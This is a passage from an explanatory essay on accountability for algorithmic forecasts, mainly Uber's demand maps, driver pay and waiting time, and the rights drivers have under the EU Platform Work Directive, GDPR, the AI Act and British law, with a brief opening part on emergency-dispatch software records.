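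A service also needs records of calls that produced no alert, including those the software failed to process. Without them, it can study false alarms but can't tell whether dispatchers are reassured when no alert appears.

Dispatchers don't have time to write long explanations during an emergency, but after the call they could pick a reason from a short list, such as a symptom the software missed or a danger at the scene. If only overrides require a reason, accepting the advice becomes the easier choice, so the service should also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where dispatchers accept the advice.

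Keeping the records conflicts with privacy, because emergency calls contain medical details and capture callers in distress. Seattle's transcription pilot sets Corti's copies to delete automatically on the city's schedule. Deletion protects patients if someone breaks into the system, but it can also destroy evidence of the software's errors. A service could keep the full record under restricted access, log everyone who opens it, and delete it after the deadlines for complaints and lawsuits have passed.

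The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is too short for emergency calls, because Washington generally allows three years to bring a negligence claim, and Hogan's case took about four years from her call to the settlement.

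## What ride-hailing platforms owe drivers for their forecasts

When a ride-hailing forecast is wrong, the driver loses a few pounds and nobody investigates, even though he may lose the same amount again on his next shift. An ambulance service, by contrast, may spend months investigating one late response.

Suppose a driver in a quiet suburb sees on his app that a district 20 minutes away should be busy. He drives the 10 km there and waits another 20 minutes without getting a request. His car uses 7 litres of petrol per 100 km at £1.40 a litre, so the drive costs £0.98 in fuel. If he would otherwise have earned £16 an hour, the 40 minutes cost him another £10.67, for a total of £11.65. The fuel figures are invented, but *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports average earnings close to £16 an hour for the British Uber drivers it studied. If he would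 have earned only £8 an hour in the suburb, the total falls to £6.31.

A trip can fail even when going was the right decision. If a successful trip would have left the driver £8 better off than staying, the drive was worth making as long as its chance of success was at least 59%. But a map of forecast earnings doesn't show him that chance.

### Why the driver can't tell what went wrong

Suppose the app predicted 12 requests and eight cars in the district for the 20 minutes the driver waited. The forecast may have been wrong, and only three requests came. It may have been out of date, because it reflected a crowd from a delayed train, and those people had gone home by the time he arrived. Uber's map, for example, would have refreshed twice during his drive. Or the 12 requests may have come as predicted, but so many other drivers followed the map that 30 cars competed for them. He may also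 have been unlucky, since 12 requests for 15 cars leave at least three drivers without a ride.

All of these look the same to the driver. He can see some of the other cars, but not the requests that went to them, and he may suspect that the app is passing him over. A driver in Binns and colleagues' study described wondering, "is it because I just rejected two just now?"

The platform can tell these explanations apart because it records the forecast, the requests and the cars. The driver would have to learn from repeated losses. If he expects the map to be right 70% of the time and it is right only 50% of the time, he needs about 44 trips to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 22 of those trips would fail, costing him roughly £256, and the company might update the model before he finished.

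### Maps, bonuses and penalties

How much a platform owes a driver for a bad forecast should depend partly on how hard the platform pushed him to follow it. If he ignores a demand map, he loses only the fares he might have earned. If the platform offers a £5 bonus for going, he also gives up £5 by staying. If it locks him out of the app for ten minutes when he refuses, he loses about £2.67 at £16 an hour and may worry about a longer suspension next time.

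The lockout costs him less than the lost bonus, but it is more clearly control because it stops him working where he is. Uber has locked out drivers in Britain who turned down too many ride requests, according to the UK Supreme Court's 2021 judgment on their employment status. A bonus can have a similar effect if the platform pays for it by cutting ordinary fares, since a driver who stays put then earns less than before.

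A platform can use the same forecast to put more or less pressure on drivers. Uber shows drivers the earnings it expects at an airport, plans to summon nearby drivers when it predicts a shortage, and wants to offer real-time incentives. In its account, Uber mentions no penalty for ignoring a notification.

Platforms say that drivers choose freely. In TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), an Uber spokesperson says the company offers drivers "total flexibility on when they work" and full transparency about the trips they accept. This is a reasonable defence of a map, because drivers can ignore it, as they mostly did with the guidance app in the Singapore trial.

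Drivers reply that pay and ratings leave them less choice than this suggests. In Binns and colleagues' workshop, one driver said that the fear of getting fewer offers was "indirectly forcing the driver to accept". Workers in several countries told Human Rights Watch that bonuses, ratings and other pressures had pushed them into accepting unsafe orders. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, argues that platforms keep testing how little workers will accept and direct work accordingly.

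Binns and colleagues found that drivers whose hourly pay held up after a change in Uber's pay system tended to accept more of the trips they were offered. The software may reward drivers for accepting trips, or drivers who accept more may just spend less time waiting. A driver who needs to cover the rent on his car tonight is less free to refuse than one with savings. The platform also influences how much drivers lose by refusing, because it sets the pay and decides how many drivers to recruit.

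### Pay and waiting time at Uber in Britain

Binns and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data. British law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and 258 Uber drivers volunteered theirs. The files covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Fifteen drivers attended a workshop that helped the researchers decide what to measure.

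The researchers compared pay before and after February 2023, when Uber began introducing dynamic pricing in London. Uber had previously taken a fixed 25% of each fare. Under dynamic pricing, the rider's fare and the driver's pay vary separately, so Uber's share changes from trip to trip.

Uber counts drivers as working when they are driving to a passenger or carrying one. An employment tribunal also counted the time they spend logged in and ready for a request. From 2020 to 2024, average pay before costs was £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's. The gap implies that drivers spent about 46% of their time waiting. Uber's measure would leave out all 40 minutes of the failed trip in the example.

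| Average pay per hour, adjusted for inflation | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Implied share of time spent on trips or driving to a pickup | 60% | 53% | −7 points |

If that share had stayed at 60%, pay including waiting time would have fallen only to about £21.54. Nearly four-fifths of the drop therefore came from longer waits. Repositioning forecasts are supposed to shorten waits, but these figures don't show whether Uber's forecasts shortened or lengthened them. Drivers in the workshop blamed the recruitment of new drivers, and some wanted more guidance from Uber about when to work.

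The averages also don't show the differences between drivers. Of the 114 drivers with records throughout the two years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Uber's average share of fares stayed at 25%, but its median share rose to 29%, and it took more than half of some fares. Its share tended to be larger on more expensive trips, so drivers may earn less than they expect in a district with high fares.

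Binns and colleagues also argue that dynamic pricing made drivers' experience less useful. They trained models on one year's trips to predict pay in another and scored them by R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, far worse than guessing the average. But one trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023, so some earlier data could still predict pay. Uber changed how it recorded fares and commissions in February 2022, which may partly explain why the 2022 model did so much worse. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, which suggests that drivers could relearn the pattern.

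The evidence on waiting is stronger because it comes from Uber's own records, but the 258 volunteers were a tiny share of Britain's 100,000 or so Uber drivers and may have been unusually dissatisfied. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on waiting from changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers.

Uber told TaxiPoint that it did not recognise the figures. It said its British drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before, and that they receive a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber earned. But total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer hours. Uber could answer the study more directly by publishing average hourly pay with waiting time included.

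### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires member states to give people who work through apps rights over the software that manages them. Most of these rights apply to self-employed drivers as well as employees.

| Duty on the platform | Who it protects | What it could give the driver who found no ride |
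|---|---|---|
| Information | All drivers | A plain explanation of the system's main inputs and their relative importance |
| Human oversight | All drivers | A review of the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, and staff with the authority to override them |
| Explanation and human review | All drivers except some "business users" | A person to discuss the decision with, and a written reply within two weeks if he asks for a review |
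| Safety and health | Employees | An assessment of accident risks and stress, and protection from undue pressure |

A person must also make any decision to suspend or close a driver's account. The Directive does not require platforms to say how accurate their forecasts are.

Most of these duties apply to "automated decision-making systems", which the Directive defines as systems that "take or support" decisions that significantly affect workers. A platform therefore can't avoid these duties just by leaving the final decision to a person. A federal agency in the United States might try to avoid its own duties that way with a dispatch prompt.

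However, the definition doesn't specify whose decision it means. Its examples, such as assigning work and setting pay, are mostly decisions a manager would make, but a driver who looks at a map decides for himself where to wait. A notification that calls him to an airport fits the definition better because the platform has chosen whom to contact.

The effect must also be significant. If the driver in the example works 40 hours a week at £16 an hour, one failed trip a month costs him about 0.4% of his pay, while one on each of five weekly shifts costs him £58 a week, or 9%. A 9% gain from the advice would count as well as a 9% loss, since the definition isn't limited to harm. Uber says its airport tools give drivers more profitable trips and less idle time, so it could hardly argue that their effect is insignificant. A regulator would probably decide that the definition covers targeted summonses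 and bonuses, but could reasonably decide either way on a map that every driver sees.

Even if the map falls outside the definition, the platform must tell drivers about all categories of decision that automated systems take or support and that affect drivers "in any manner". The safety duties also cover such systems, but only for employees. A driver could therefore be entitled to know that the map exists and what it is for, but not to an explanation of why it failed.

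The Directive's right to human review has an exception for business users, who are self-employed people selling to consumers through an online intermediary. The EU's Court of Justice treated Uber as a transport service in 2017 but a Romanian taxi-booking app as an information service in 2020. Licensed taxi drivers who use such an app might therefore lose the right to human review, while Uber drivers keep it.

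Pressuring drivers to follow a forecast can also affect their employment status. The Directive presumes that a driver is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the driver, and the platform then has to prove otherwise. According to its preamble, control can include punishment and other forms of pressure. This gives platforms a good reason not to penalise drivers who ignore a forecast, but a cautious company might also withhold useful advice to avoid looking like an employer.

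### Which countries met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to an EUobserver count reported in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). Human Rights Watch had listed Estonia, Italy and Slovakia, but not Lithuania, in late November, and Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) gave the same three on 1 December.

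Some other countries had made partial progress towards implementing the Directive. According to 444, Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic met parts of the Directive. Poland published a draft on 6 August, according to The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026). Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November.

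Existing national rules may not help ride-hailing drivers. Spain presumes that delivery riders are employees but does not extend this to ride-hailing, according to lawyers interviewed for Mondaq. In Germany, the Federal Labour Court ruled in January 2026 that a delivery area run purely through an app can't have its own works council, the body that would normally represent staff when a company introduces new software.

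A driver generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until the driver's country has put it into national law. The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to court, and the court can fine them. Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay in putting a whistle-blower directive into law. Such fines go to the EU, so they wouldn't compensate drivers.

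### What data-protection law and the AI Act add

Drivers in countries that missed the deadline can still use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people extra rights when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these rights in cases drivers had brought against Uber and its competitor Ola.

Uber argued that its staff had been involved in decisions to close drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic in most of the disputed cases. It also ordered Uber to explain how its software allocated rides and set fares, and Ola to disclose information about the fraud scores and earnings profiles it kept on drivers. The companies' trade secrecy claims did not justify withholding all of this.

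The rulings help drivers more with ride allocation than with demand maps. The court accepted that allocation affects drivers significantly because their income depends on it, and their income also depends on where they wait. But if a driver chooses to follow a map, software alone doesn't decide where he waits. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A driver could argue the same about a forecast he relies on. The comparison is weak, though, because the lender uses the score to decide about somebody else, while the driver decides for himself.

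The GDPR also entitles him to his own data, including his location and the offers he received. This data would confirm that he waited 20 minutes for nothing, but it wouldn't show how many other drivers had come. Pooling drivers' data at the scale of the British study wouldn't solve this, because 258 drivers out of 100,000 would include, on average, fewer than one of the 30 drivers in the district.

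The EU AI Act's high-risk category for employment covers systems that make decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, monitor and evaluate workers, or allocate tasks based on "individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". A map that shows every driver the same expected demand for each district does none of these things. A system that summons the nearest ten drivers probably doesn't either, because it selects them by location rather than by behaviour or personal characteristics.

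A system that learns which drivers tend to follow its recommendations and targets those drivers uses individual behaviour. It is less clear whether it allocates a "task", because waiting somewhere isn't a ride, but a regulator could count a paid move to an airport as a task. If the platform also offers smaller bonuses to drivers it expects to go anyway, it is making a decision about their pay. The high-risk duties will apply to such systems only from December 2027.

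Platforms therefore have the fewest obligations for the shared map, although it is the kind of forecast most likely to send too many drivers to the same place. Personalised advice can reduce crowding, but it also lets a platform treat drivers differently in ways they can't see. The Act addresses that risk but largely does not cover crowding.

### British drivers' waiting time counts as work

Britain has done more about waiting time than about explanations. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers are "workers", a category between employees and the self-employed that carries rights to the minimum wage and paid holiday. It upheld the tribunal's view that drivers are working when logged in and available. The 40 minutes in the example would therefore count as working time.

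Binns and colleagues say that Uber still pays only for trips and the drive to each pickup. This can be lawful because the minimum wage applies to average pay over a pay period, so well-paid trips can make up for unpaid waits. TaxiPoint reports that running costs leave many drivers below the minimum, but Binns and colleagues did not measure those costs.

British law has no close equivalent of the Directive's rules on platforms' software. A British driver can use data-protection law to request his records, as the 258 volunteers did, but may still not learn why a forecast sent him to an empty district. In a country that has implemented the Directive, he would be more likely to get an explanation, but whether he was paid for the wait would depend on his employment status and national law.

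### What platforms should provide

The most useful information would be how often drivers who followed each map got a ride, broken down by time of day and length of drive. A driver who needs a 59% chance of getting a ride could then ignore a zone where only 45% of similar trips had led to one. Platforms should also publish how many requests and cars each district had, a few days after each forecast, so that drivers can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the district had filled with other drivers.

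Platforms should also show drivers how uncertain a forecast is. Suppose drivers in one district nearly always earn between £16 and £20 an hour, while those in another earn £6 on half of evenings and £30 on the rest. Both districts average £18, but a driver with a bill to pay tomorrow may prefer the first. Uber's airport model predicts a spread of earnings, yet the app shows drivers only a signal based on the average. Uber is considering showing a range, or hiding the forecast when expected earnings are both high and uncertain. A range seems better, because a driver can't tell a hidden high forecast from a low one.

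A platform that directs particular drivers to move should pay those who get no offer. Suppose it needs five more cars at an airport and summons 15. If the trip takes 20 minutes, each of the ten unneeded drivers loses £6.31 and the platform loses nothing. The fifteenth driver may have only a 10% chance of being needed. If the platform would make £5 from his ride, summoning him earns it 50p on average. If it had to pay him £6.31 for a wasted trip, summoning him would also cost it £5.68 on average, so it would not summon him.

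Payment would also make drivers more willing to help when the platform needs them. With £6.31 guaranteed, the driver in the first example would need only a 40% chance of success instead of 59%. The case for payment is much weaker for an ordinary map, because a driver who picks his own destination takes a risk the platform didn't ask him to take.

Drivers' representatives need enough data to check all this. The Directive lets them request average hours and income but doesn't specify whether hours include waiting, and Binns and colleagues' figures show that leaving waiting out can nearly double reported hourly pay. The researchers had to work around missing trip identifiers and couldn't calculate Uber's share of fares for a year of the data. A better file would list, for each district and ten-minute period, the forecast, the numbers of drivers notified, requests and cars, and the average wait.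 It wouldn't need any driver's name or route.

Platforms can object that drivers would game such rules. In 2019 the television station WJLA reported that drivers at an airport near Washington were switching off their apps together to push up fares. They did this without any published accuracy figures, and publishing last week's success rates would give them little more to exploit. Payments for wasted trips are easier to abuse, since a driver could refuse every ride and still collect one. Requiring drivers to accept every offer would stop that, but it would also bring back the penalty for refusing. A simpler rule would pay only drivers who received no offer while they waited, and cap the number of claims.

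Trade secrecy is a better reason to protect a model's code than its results. A competitor can't rebuild a forecast from the percentage of drivers who found a ride. Uber's engineers have already published the general design of their airport models and many of the inputs. If they also published the precision of their short-wait forecasts, and not only how much it improved, they would reveal little more about how the model works. When an audit needs confidential details, the Directive requires member states to let courts order platforms to disclose them, with measures to protect confidentiality. It also allows workers' representatives to bring in an expert, whose reasonable costs the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country.
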